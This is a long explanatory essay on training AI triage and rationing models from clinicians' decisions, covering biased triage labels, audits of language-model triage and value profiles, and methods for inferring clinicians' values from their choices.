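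At the top of the scale, triage nurses put the sickest patients first, since everyone else can usually wait. Crisis protocols often do the opposite. A nurse assigns level 1 to a patient whose organs are failing, but White and Lo's Pittsburgh policy gives that patient the most points for short-term survival, and more points mean lower priority. A model that copied nurses perfectly could recommend giving the last ventilator to the patient the policy ranks lowest. Reversing the nurses' ranking wouldn't help, because most patients at the bottom of it don't need a ventilator.

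Intensive care admissions in normal times are less like crisis triage than they look, because the doctor mostly asks whether this patient would benefit from a bed and seldom has to choose who will go without. The decision also depends on how many beds are free. A model that isn't given that number will learn an average of the more lenient decisions doctors make when many beds are free and the stricter ones they make when few are.

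Orders that limit treatment raise a different problem, because many record what the patient wanted. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients aged 85 with severe pneumonia had declined a ventilator and the other 60 received one. A model without access to patients' wishes will give the next such patient a 60% probability of ventilation. That is a fine forecast of what staff will do, but if a hospital used it to rank people in a shortage, a patient who wanted the ventilator would lose priority because other people of the same age had declined one.

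Some of what a model learns from ordinary clinical decisions should carry over to a crisis, such as the danger of low oxygen or sudden confusion. But the model can equally well learn habits about whose symptoms to take seriously. Researchers have looked for those habits most closely in emergency triage.

### What nurses' triage levels contain

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States, all for one of five common complaints. Among patients with chest pain, the mean ESI level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. The gap between White and Black patients is equivalent to rating 7 in 100 Black patients one level less urgent. Yet physicians then provided more care to Black patients with chest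 pain, who averaged 4.32 units on a billing measure of visit intensity, against 3.55 for White patients.

If the Black patients had really been less ill, one would expect less work. Age explains some of the difference in levels, since the median age was 56 for White patients and 41 for Black patients. But most of the gaps remained among patients under 50. Black and White patients with shortness of breath, however, got the same levels on average.

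In a larger study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Sax, Warton and colleagues compared the levels nurses assigned with what later happened in the same visit. They used 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They counted a patient as undertriaged if, for example, a nurse had assigned level 3 and the patient then needed a critical drug. They counted a patient at level 2 or 3 as overtriaged if staff had used fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. By these definitions, nurses got the level wrong in 32.2% of visits, nearly always by making it too urgent.

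In the raw counts, nurses' triage levels were less accurate for Black patients in both directions. Nurses undertriaged them in 4.0% of visits, against 3.1% for White patients, and overtriaged them in 34.6%, against 26.0%. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026), a physician's column on the same study, reports that the widest gap is between Black men and White women, with the men 41% more likely to be undertriaged. A model trained on these levels would learn from labels that are wrong more often for Black patients and that more often understate how ill they are. The correct levels also depend on human judgment, because staff chose the tests and drugs that define them.

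The evidence on language is more limited. In the Californian data, patients whose main language was English accounted for 91.6% of all visits and 91.7% of the undertriaged ones, so the raw figures show no disadvantage for patients with another main language. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, which covers behavioural health visits, reports undertriage in 10.4% of visits by children from families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% of visits by children from families who preferred English. Rates by race were almost equal in that study. A developer can't assume that one group of hospitals will show the same disparities, or lack of them, as another.

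### A model that copied the nurses

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital to see what it would learn from such labels. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, they report that the trained model reproduced the recorded levels about as well as one expert reproduces another's. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises larger misses more heavily, was 0.72, compared with published figures of 0.61 to 0.81 for human experts.

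The researchers then had a second language model rewrite 72,444 test records, changing only the patient's sex. Two reviewers checked a sample of the rewritten notes and found almost no errors. When the team ran both versions of each record through the triage model, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent level. In an American dataset the difference was 2.2 points.

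The effect is small, about a hundredth of a level per patient in Bordeaux, and the researchers don't treat it as proof that nurses at the bedside treat women differently. It was largest at level 3, where nurses have the most room for judgment. The model was also unstable for both sexes. Changing a patient's sex altered the level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs and 28% of the American ones. Most of those changes cancelled out, so for any one American patient this instability was a bigger problem than the bias.

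In California, by contrast, nurses undertriaged men slightly more often than women (3.7% of visits against 3.0%). The two results are compatible because the Bordeaux test compared identical records, while the Californian figures compare all men with all women, who come in with different illnesses.

When Guerra-Adames's team removed all signs of patients' sex from the records and retrained the model, the gap between the paired versions disappeared. This fix is easy, but the labels still came from nurses who knew each patient's sex. If nurses underrate a complaint that mostly women have, a model trained on records that never mention sex will still learn to underrate it.

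### Training on what happened next

The alternative is to train on what later happens to patients. ACEP Now favors this approach, arguing that the ESI relies heavily on the nurse's intuition, which risks bias and unwanted variation. Levin and colleagues studied a tool trained this way in three American emergency departments. After the departments introduced it, nurses put 35% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24%, and the median visit shortened from 311 to 292 minutes. The departments handled 9.6% more visits, and revenue rose by $15.4 million.

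These figures come from a study co-written by staff of Danaher, the tool's maker. They measure speed and income, but not whether the patients who moved to the fast track were safe there. About three-quarters of patients ended up at levels 3 to 5, where the tool's recommendation depends on the predicted probability of admission. So for most patients, the tool partly imitates the admitting doctor instead of the nurse, which has the advantage that the doctor decides later, with test results.

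Models of this kind rank patients well. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of adults and found an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting critical care or deterioration. In four studies that compared the models directly with nurses' ESI levels, the models' AUROC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because developers trained them to predict those events, whereas a nurse's ESI level also has to predict how many tests a patient will need.

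Ashour and El-Banna also projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Most people would probably accept a few false alarms to catch one critical illness, but in a crowded department each false alarm makes someone else wait, so someone again has to decide where to set the threshold. The review found only projections about fairness between groups, not observed results. The claim that outcome-trained tools are fairer than nurses therefore still rests mostly on how developers build them.

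### Frequent visitors and psychiatric histories

A model can also pick up clinicians' attitudes without being trained on any triage levels. *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, by Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern in *npj Digital Medicine*, examines three openly available language models. UT Southwestern announced the study in October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*.

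Jarrett's team took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, where only one later got worse, and asked three models which patient to see first. With neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who would get worse. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and asked again.

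*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect, so a hospital that audited these models only for racial bias could have passed them.

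The comparison of wordings is harder to interpret because the versions didn't always state the same facts. Stigmatizing versions had a worse effect than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But one pair compared a patient with opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy with a patient who had injected heroin that day. Those are different medical situations, though if anything the second should worry a triage nurse more, so giving that patient a lower priority is hard to defend.

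The design also counts any detail that lowers a model's estimate of risk as harmful, since the researchers added it to the patient who did get worse. If frequent visitors are less likely than others to deteriorate, a model that used this fact correctly would still fail some of the pairs. A hospital might still reasonably not want the model to use this fact, because it could lead the model to underestimate the risk to a frequent visitor who really is ill.

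UT Southwestern points out that staff are known to take patients less seriously once someone has called them "frequent flyers". The models may have learned to do the same from text that clinicians wrote, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that. The results also differed a good deal between models, so they can't be used to measure clinicians' own bias.

### The case for copying

There is still a good case for learning from clinicians. Individual judgments are noisy, and a model fitted to thousands of them averages much of the noise away. If each of eleven clinicians is right 70% of the time, and they err independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time. In Sax's data, undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals. A single model fitted to all 21 would treat the same record the same way everywhere. Black patients, whose triage levels were the least accurate, might also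 benefit.

However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the question has a right answer. If most of the eleven doubt frequent visitors, a majority vote keeps that doubt and discards the views of those who don't share it. In the case of the 80-year-old and the 30-year-old, nobody had made an error, so pooling the hundred choices only replaced the minority's principle with the majority's.

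Clinicians also know things they can't easily write down. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave the same 50 triage conversations to three expert clinicians and six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The clinicians' triage levels matched the reference levels almost perfectly (weighted kappas of 0.89 to 0.94), while the best model reached only 0.30. The clinicians tended to wait for more of the conversation before deciding, while the models relied on the patient's opening complaint and made poor use of the rest. A language model had written the conversations from records whose triage level was already known, which may have made the level easier for an expert to spot, but the gap is very wide.

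How much of this skill a model can copy depends on whether the record contains the information the nurse used. A nurse may know from experience how to weigh a fast pulse against a normal temperature, and a model can learn that weighting because both numbers are in the record. A nurse may also notice that a patient looks grey and can't finish a sentence. If nobody writes that down, the record shows an urgent level with no visible cause, and the effect of the nurse's best observation is treated as noise in training.

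A hospital could get around this by asking the nurse for a judgment and feeding it to the model. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this at six New York hospitals, where triage nurses predicted which patients would need admission. According to Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses were right 81.6% of the time, and a model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits was right 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't help.

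*Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* reports that nurses in an Ontario hospital foresaw only 30% to 40% of the admissions. So unwritten knowledge doesn't seem to add much for this task. But the New York model also used text from the records, which may already have included some of what the nurses had noticed.

Triage nurses do more than predict admissions. Sax's team compared their automatic definition of correct triage with clinicians' reading of 200 charts. The few disagreements came from things that electronic records capture badly, such as pain and psychosocial problems. A patient with a kidney stone may be in agony and still go home the same day, without surgery or admission. A model trained on deaths, operations and admissions would leave that patient waiting. If nurses regularly move such patients forward, a model that copies them will too.

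## Can clinicians' values be recovered from their decisions?

A hospital might want a model that keeps its clinicians' priorities but corrects their forecasts. An imitation model can't do this, because developers train it only on the clinicians' choices. They would have to infer from those choices what each clinician expected to happen and what each thought mattered.

### Two doctors with the same record

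Suppose Dr. Reed admits patients to intensive care when their chance of benefiting seems to be above 30%, but underestimates each patient's chance by 10 percentage points. Dr. Moss estimates them correctly and admits patients whose chance is above 40%. Both doctors admit exactly the patients whose real chance is above 40%, so their records look the same.

Let p be the real chance, e the amount by which a doctor underestimates it, and t the doctor's threshold. The doctor admits a patient when p − e > t, which is the same as

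p > t + e

The choices reveal only the sum t + e, which is 0.4 for both Dr. Reed (0.3 + 0.1) and Dr. Moss (0.4 + 0). This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of this kind of data could distinguish two explanations. A million more admissions would give a very precise estimate of the sum but would not show how much of it is t and how much is e.

The difference matters once the hospital gets better forecasts. Given an accurate estimate of 35% for a new patient, Dr. Reed would admit the patient and Dr. Moss would not. Their thresholds imply that Dr. Reed considers a missed chance to help about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted admission, while Dr. Moss considers it 1.5 times as bad. Software that combined accurate forecasts with the 40% cut-off in the records would turn away patients whom Dr. Reed would admit given the same forecasts.

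The error might also affect only one group. A doctor who underestimates disabled patients' chances of survival by 10 percentage points leaves the same record of decisions as one who forecasts correctly but requires disabled patients to have a chance 10 points higher than other patients. Better evidence about survival could change the first doctor's decisions but not the second's.

### Inferring goals from behavior

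Inverse reinforcement learning is a general method for inferring goals from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and software searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and searches for a reward function that would make it the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people often prefer this method to imitation when a system has to outperform humans or work in unfamiliar situations. Ventilator rationing would be an unfamiliar situation for nearly every clinician in the records.

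Even if a doctor reasons perfectly, their decisions may not fully determine their values. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choices. This doesn't matter for one doctor, but averaging two doctors' values requires deciding how to put them on a common scale. The cases in the data may also be too similar to distinguish between different values. If the younger patient always had the better chance of survival, a doctor who favored the young and a doctor who wanted to save the most lives would make identical choices. Records of cases in which the older patient had the better chance would distinguish the two.

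Real people make mistakes, and researchers usually allow for this by assuming that better options are more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(α × R(a)) / Σ exp(α × R(a′))

R(a) is the reward for action a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and a higher α means fewer mistakes. With α = 1 and two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. The formula accounts for random mistakes but not for errors that always go the same way. A researcher applying it to the doctor who underestimates disabled patients would conclude that the doctor cares less about them.

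Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer from people's behavior without assuming anything about how they fall short of rationality. They split an explanation of behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into choices and includes any biases. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behavior.

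Take a doctor who always gives the last ventilator to the patient most likely to survive. Each of these explanations predicts every one of the doctor's choices:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor pursues it |
|---|---|
| As many survivors as possible | Competently |
| As few survivors as possible | By always choosing what serves that goal worst |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what the doctor does in fact do | Competently |

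Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By that measure, the explanations in the last two rows are always close to the simplest possible, because building them from a description of the behavior takes very little extra code. The explanation in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the way of pursuing it.

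For a doctor this consistent, the sensible explanation is also short, so Occam's razor doesn't clearly favor either one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that for real people the sensible explanation would be longer than the alternatives because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

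Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious reply that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody could learn them from observation alone. They also cite an early attempt to use one, in which a program starts by treating a person as nearly rational and then learns from data how the person departs from rationality.

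The theorem rules out recovering values from behavior alone, but not from behavior combined with a few assumptions. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that doctors want their patients to live, which excludes the possibility that a doctor is trying to kill people and failing. That assumption doesn't distinguish Dr. Reed from Dr. Moss, who both mean well and are fairly competent, so telling them apart takes a different kind of data.

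### What radiologists' missed cases reveal

Economists studying why doctors treat similar patients differently have often had to assume part of the answer. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, for instance, separates doctors' readiness to order a scan from how much patients gain by it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that this approach assumes doctors are equally skilled at ranking patients, so any remaining difference must come from their thresholds for ordering a scan.

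Chan's team wanted to let both skill and preferences vary. They used 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so the choice of radiologist was close to random among patients at the same place and time of day, week and year. The team checked this against 77 characteristics of the patients and orders, and found small imbalances overall and negligible ones in a subset of 44 sites, where the main results also held.

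The team could also identify some of the radiologists' mistakes. It counted a case as missed if a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days, though it allowed for some patients having developed pneumonia after the X-ray. False alarms were harder to identify, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

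If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. In the data, they missed more, which suggests that radiologists differed in skill. For example, two radiologists could each read X-rays for 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. If one diagnoses 90 patients and misses 5 cases, 45 diagnoses are correct and 45 are false alarms. If the other diagnoses 120 and misses 15, 35 diagnoses are correct and 85 are false alarms. The second radiologist makes more of both kinds of error, and no view about which kind is worse can explain that. Random assignment justifies assuming that both had about 50 patients with pneumonia.

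To measure radiologists' preferences, the team needed a fuller model, in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Skill is the correlation between that signal and the patient's underlying condition. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. As in the emergency referral example, if a missed case is β times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + β). The average β was 6.71, which gives a threshold of about 13%. β ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, so the thresholds ranged from about 15% down to 11%.

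These values are fairly similar, given how much the radiologists' results differed. When Chan and colleagues simulated radiologists with equal skill, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in missed cases by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on missed cases. Less skilled radiologists tended to diagnose more patients because they were less sure and wanted to avoid the harm of a missed case. Someone who looked only at their diagnosis rates could have mistaken lower skill for more cautious values. Making everyone use the same threshold would have produced worse results overall, judged by how the average radiologist weighed missed cases against false positives.

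The evidence that skill varies is strong because it requires few assumptions beyond random assignment. The figure of 6.71 requires more, including that the signals follow a bell-shaped distribution and that radiologists know how skilled they are. Chan's team acknowledges that a radiologist who is wrong about their own skill would look the same in the data as one who weighs the errors unusually. This is the same problem as with Dr. Reed and Dr. Moss, except that there the mistaken belief was about patients.

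Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) give some reason to doubt that assumption. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they gave radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. An unfamiliar AI tool isn't the same as an ordinary X-ray, but the result suggests that professionals don't always combine evidence the way economists model it.

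### Could any values justify these decisions?

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks only whether any values would make sense of a person's decisions, given accurate beliefs. If none would, the person must be making prediction mistakes, and a researcher can conclude this without finding out what the person values.

Rambachan applies the test to bail judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial and are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant won't come back to court. Judges may learn things in the courtroom that never reach the records, and the test allows for any amount of such private information. But it then needs two more things, because without them any set of decisions can be justified.

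Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, but comparing judges can put an upper limit on how many would not have. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total can't exceed 28. If the court assigns cases randomly, the same limit applies to the strict judge, who releases 60, of whom 10 fail to appear. So at most 18 of the strict judge's 40 detained defendants, or 45%, would have failed to appear.

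The other ingredient is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that certain facts affect a judge's predictions but not the judge's values. Suppose judges may hold defendants of different races or ages to different standards, but use a criminal record only to predict behavior. The strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age with longer records, and half of them fail to appear. A judge with a single threshold for that race and age can't sensibly release people with an average risk of 50% while detaining people with an average risk of 45% or less, so the judge has ranked them wrongly, wherever the threshold is set.

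Rambachan ran the test on the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided 243,118 between them. After correcting for testing many judges at once, Rambachan found mistakes by 20% of them when their values could depend on the defendant's race and age, and by 32% when their values could depend on race and the seriousness of the charge. The mistaken judges treated predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike.

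Judges who pass the test may still be making mistakes that it can't detect, and their values remain mostly unknown. Others may fail despite having accurate beliefs because their values break the exclusion restriction, for example if they think that people with long records deserve detention whatever their risk.

It is useful in practice because it lets someone correct a mistake without first settling an argument about values. Rambachan estimated that using an algorithm in place of the mistaken judges would do at least as well as leaving them alone if it decided only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes were. Replacing those judges entirely could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention. A hospital could in principle limit a model in the same way, letting it overrule clinicians only where no reasonable values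 would support their ranking.

### Liver transplants over 25 years

Both studies treat a decision-maker's values as fairly stable, but medical practice changes. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, tried to track this change using American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020, which show who was on the waiting list for each donated liver and who received it. Their method scores each candidate by a weighted sum of eight features, such as age, creatinine and whether the patient is on life support. It assumes that higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be chosen, and estimates how the weights changed over the years.

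In 2000, creatinine and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, had the least weight. Their weights rose sharply over the following years, fell towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. The program was given no information about policy, but these shifts coincide with changes in policy and practice. The MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease and relies heavily on those two tests, came into use in 2002. Doctors then increasingly obtained exceptions for patients whose needs the score didn't capture, such as those with liver cancer, until an official cap on exception points took effect in 2015.

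Hüyük and colleagues describe the weights as the decision-makers' changing knowledge. But a growing weight on creatinine could mean either that doctors had learned how well it predicts death or that they had come to care more about treating the sickest first. Here the most likely explanation is that the rules changed and people followed them. The team claims only to give a readable account of how people were in effect behaving, not to have found their real intentions. Such an account is useful for checking whether a new policy has changed practice. In simulations where the researchers knew the true weights, one of their two methods always came closest to them, but the simulated decision-makers had no motives except those the researchers gave them.

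### Asking people directly

A survey can avoid much of this trouble by stating the facts, as Heydari's did, so that different forecasts shouldn't lead to different answers. Researchers have used such surveys to study who should get a kidney and to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchanges.

People don't always give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examines how much answers about kidney allocation fluctuate, and warns that AI tools built on unstable answers may not match the values of the people who gave them. Someone who picks the older patient on Monday and the younger one on Thursday may consider their claims almost equal, in which case the inconsistency reflects that person's values. They may also have changed their mind, or been tired on Monday. A model fitted to both answers will give each patient a 50% chance of being picked, whichever explanation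 is true.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compared models of individuals with models of groups, using answers collected over two weeks. The individual models predicted answers best in both datasets. One would expect this if people weigh the same facts differently, and it means a single set of "public values" may describe few members of the public.

Even a model of one person can have the wrong form. Researchers often assume that people add up points for each fact about a patient, much as the liver study did. Someone might instead look at life expectancy first and consider age only when the patients' life expectancies are close. A points formula could match that person's answers for most pairs of patients but fail on an unusual pair, where a hospital would most want guidance. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025),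 based on interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation, cautions that models that don't fit how people reason can be less accurate and reduce people's trust in AI systems. The interviewees didn't need experience allocating kidneys, so transplant doctors may reason differently.

Stated values may also differ from the ones people act on. In Heydari's survey, many clinicians picked a patient whom their own preferred policy would have passed over. A developer who knew both a clinician's preferred policy and their choice would still have to decide which was the mistake.

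### Which conditions hold in intensive care triage?

Patients in ordinary intensive care may be assigned to doctors almost at random, because doctors work in shifts and patients can't choose when they become critically ill. This is less likely in a crisis. White and Lo's policy gives the decision to a triage officer, and if one officer makes all the decisions, there is nobody to compare that officer with. The samples are also much smaller. Chan's radiologists read about 1,460 X-rays each on average, and each of Rambachan's 25 judges had at least 5,000 cases, whereas Walsh's ventilator study covered 674 patients in all.

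Triage records, like bail records, have a selective labels problem, because they don't show how patients who were turned away would have fared if admitted. Comparing strict and lenient doctors could put bounds on those missing outcomes, but some recorded deaths would still reflect a later doctor's decision to withdraw treatment.

Radiologists and judges decide each case more or less on its own, but a doctor's choice in a shortage can be understood only by knowing how many beds were free and who else was waiting. The transplant records include the whole waiting list for each liver. Hospital records would need to include everyone waiting for each ventilator. Without that information, a doctor facing a full ward could be mistaken for one with harsher values.

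The assumption that clinicians' beliefs are accurate is especially doubtful in crisis triage. When a radiologist misses pneumonia, some of the patients come back within days, but doctors seldom learn that a prognosis was too pessimistic, as Mertens and colleagues pointed out.

An exclusion restriction is plausible for some facts. A low platelet count probably matters to a triage doctor only as a sign of danger, so Rambachan's test could in principle check whether doctors misread platelet counts among patients of similar age, disability and long-term health. The test couldn't do the same for disability, because a disability can affect both a doctor's forecast and how much the doctor values the patient's survival. The critics of Alabama's criteria wanted to know whether disability was affecting how much doctors valued a patient's survival.

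Hospitals could learn more about doctors' values by having them write down each patient's chance of benefiting before they decide. Dr. Reed's notes would show admissions starting at an estimated 30%, and the admitted patients would benefit about 10 percentage points more often than Dr. Reed predicted. Dr. Moss's notes would show admissions starting at 40%, and the estimates would match the results. Doctors who knew that someone would compare their estimates with their decisions might adjust the estimates to fit, so the hospital would have to collect them before the doctors knew how many beds were free.

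## What values do language models show in clinical dilemmas?

In a behavioural audit, researchers give a language model a case, record its recommendation, change one detail and ask again. The audit requires no access to the model's training data or inner workings. Doctors are harder to test this way, because few have time to work through fifty hypothetical cases, and a doctor who got the same case ten times would remember the earlier answers.

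*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually thorough study. It uses VALUEPRISM, which combines 50 clinical dilemmas with a method for turning the answers into a value profile, an estimate of the relative weight a decision-maker gives to competing values. The values are the four principles that medical ethics courses usually teach: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing what is best for the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including when resources are limited). The principles are not ranked, so doctors who accept all four can still disagree about a case.

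In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, perhaps with severe disabilities, but it is too early to know how severe. Her parents want all treatment to continue, several clinicians think it has become disproportionate, and the law permits either course. The doctor must recommend either continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and keeping her comfortable.

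### From choices to a profile

Each option in a case has a tag of +1 for each principle it promotes, −1 for each it violates, and 0 for the rest. The eight tags form the case's tag matrix. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives four differences, Δ, each between −2 and 2. Chandak's team excluded cases in which one option was clearly better on the principles, because choosing it would reveal nothing about priorities.

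If p is the probability that a decision-maker picks the first option, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w(v) × Δ(v)

where the sum runs over the four principles and w(v) is the weight of principle v. A computer finds the weights that best fit the decision-maker's choices in all 50 cases.

Suppose the first option is to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, and the second is to let the patient leave. Holding the patient violates autonomy and promotes nonmaleficence, and letting the patient leave does the reverse, so the differences are −2 for autonomy and +2 for nonmaleficence. If a doctor's weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for nonmaleficence, the sum is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, which gives a 35% probability that the doctor recommends the hold.

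To turn weights into shares that add up to 100%, the team used

share(v) = exp(w(v) / 0.262) / Σ exp(w(v′) / 0.262)

and chose the number 0.262 because it best recovered the known profiles of 500 simulated decision-makers. If the same doctor's other weights are 0.3 for beneficence and 0 for justice, the profile is 52% autonomy, 24% beneficence, 16% nonmaleficence and 8% justice. The 52% doesn't mean that autonomy settles 52% of the doctor's cases. It is a way of expressing how far one weight exceeds the others, and the formula stretches the differences somewhat.

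### Twelve models and 25 physicians

In January 2026 the team gave each case to 12 language models ten times and told them to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Between January and June, 25 American physicians answered each case once.

The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. In contrast, each model seldom changed its answer to a given case. The team measured variation in answers with entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that chose one of the two options. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The median across cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The models' answers were also no more likely to vary on the cases that divided physicians most.

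The two entropies measure different things, however, since the models' shows how consistently one model repeats its answer and the physicians' shows how much 25 people agree. A physician who could see the newborn's case afresh ten times might recommend the same thing every time. Agreement between pairs is a fairer comparison. Two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the pair, and two physicians did so in 38% to 82%. The team also seems to have kept the two options in the same order for all ten runs, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have appeared to have a firm preference about the case itself.

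Earlier language models were less consistent. In a 2024 study, Kohane asked GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two patients should get the only free appointment the next day, and ran the test three times on the same 200 pairs. GPT-4o's answers agreed across the three runs slightly less than chance would predict (a kappa of −0.14). All three models agreed only weakly with Kohane's choices (kappas of 0.17 to 0.23), and hardly at all on the difficult pairs. After being shown 100 of his other choices, GPT-4o agreed with him slightly more, while the other two models agreed with him less.

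The value profiles in VALUEPRISM differ widely between models. The table gives seven of the 12, with a distance measure that is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
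| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

To decide which models were unusual, the team measured how far each physician's profile lay from the pooled profile of the other physicians. In 95% of these comparisons, the distance was below 0.147. The last four models in the table exceed this threshold, two of them only slightly. All four gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, but GLM 4.6 gave it 11.1% and stayed below the threshold, so a low weight on autonomy wasn't enough to make a model unusual.

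Staying inside the physicians' range is also fairly easy, because their autonomy shares varied from 16.7% to 81.3%. Some of that spread is noise, since each physician's profile rests on only 50 answers. In a statistical model that allows for this noise, the same four language models fell outside the range, and four more, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably did too. In the individual figures, six of the 12 language models gave autonomy less weight than any of the 25 physicians did.

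### How firm are the profiles?

A profile depends on the tags, and physicians don't fully agree on them. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them gave the same tag 59% of the time on average. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, and less often about whether the option promoted or violated that principle.

The team then recalculated the profiles, replacing an original tag only where most of the new taggers had chosen a different one. This changed 38 of the 400 tags, yet the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top value for only 6. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large still closest and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still furthest. The claim that GPT-5.2 chose differently from these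 physicians is therefore much better supported than the claim that it puts beneficence first and autonomy last.

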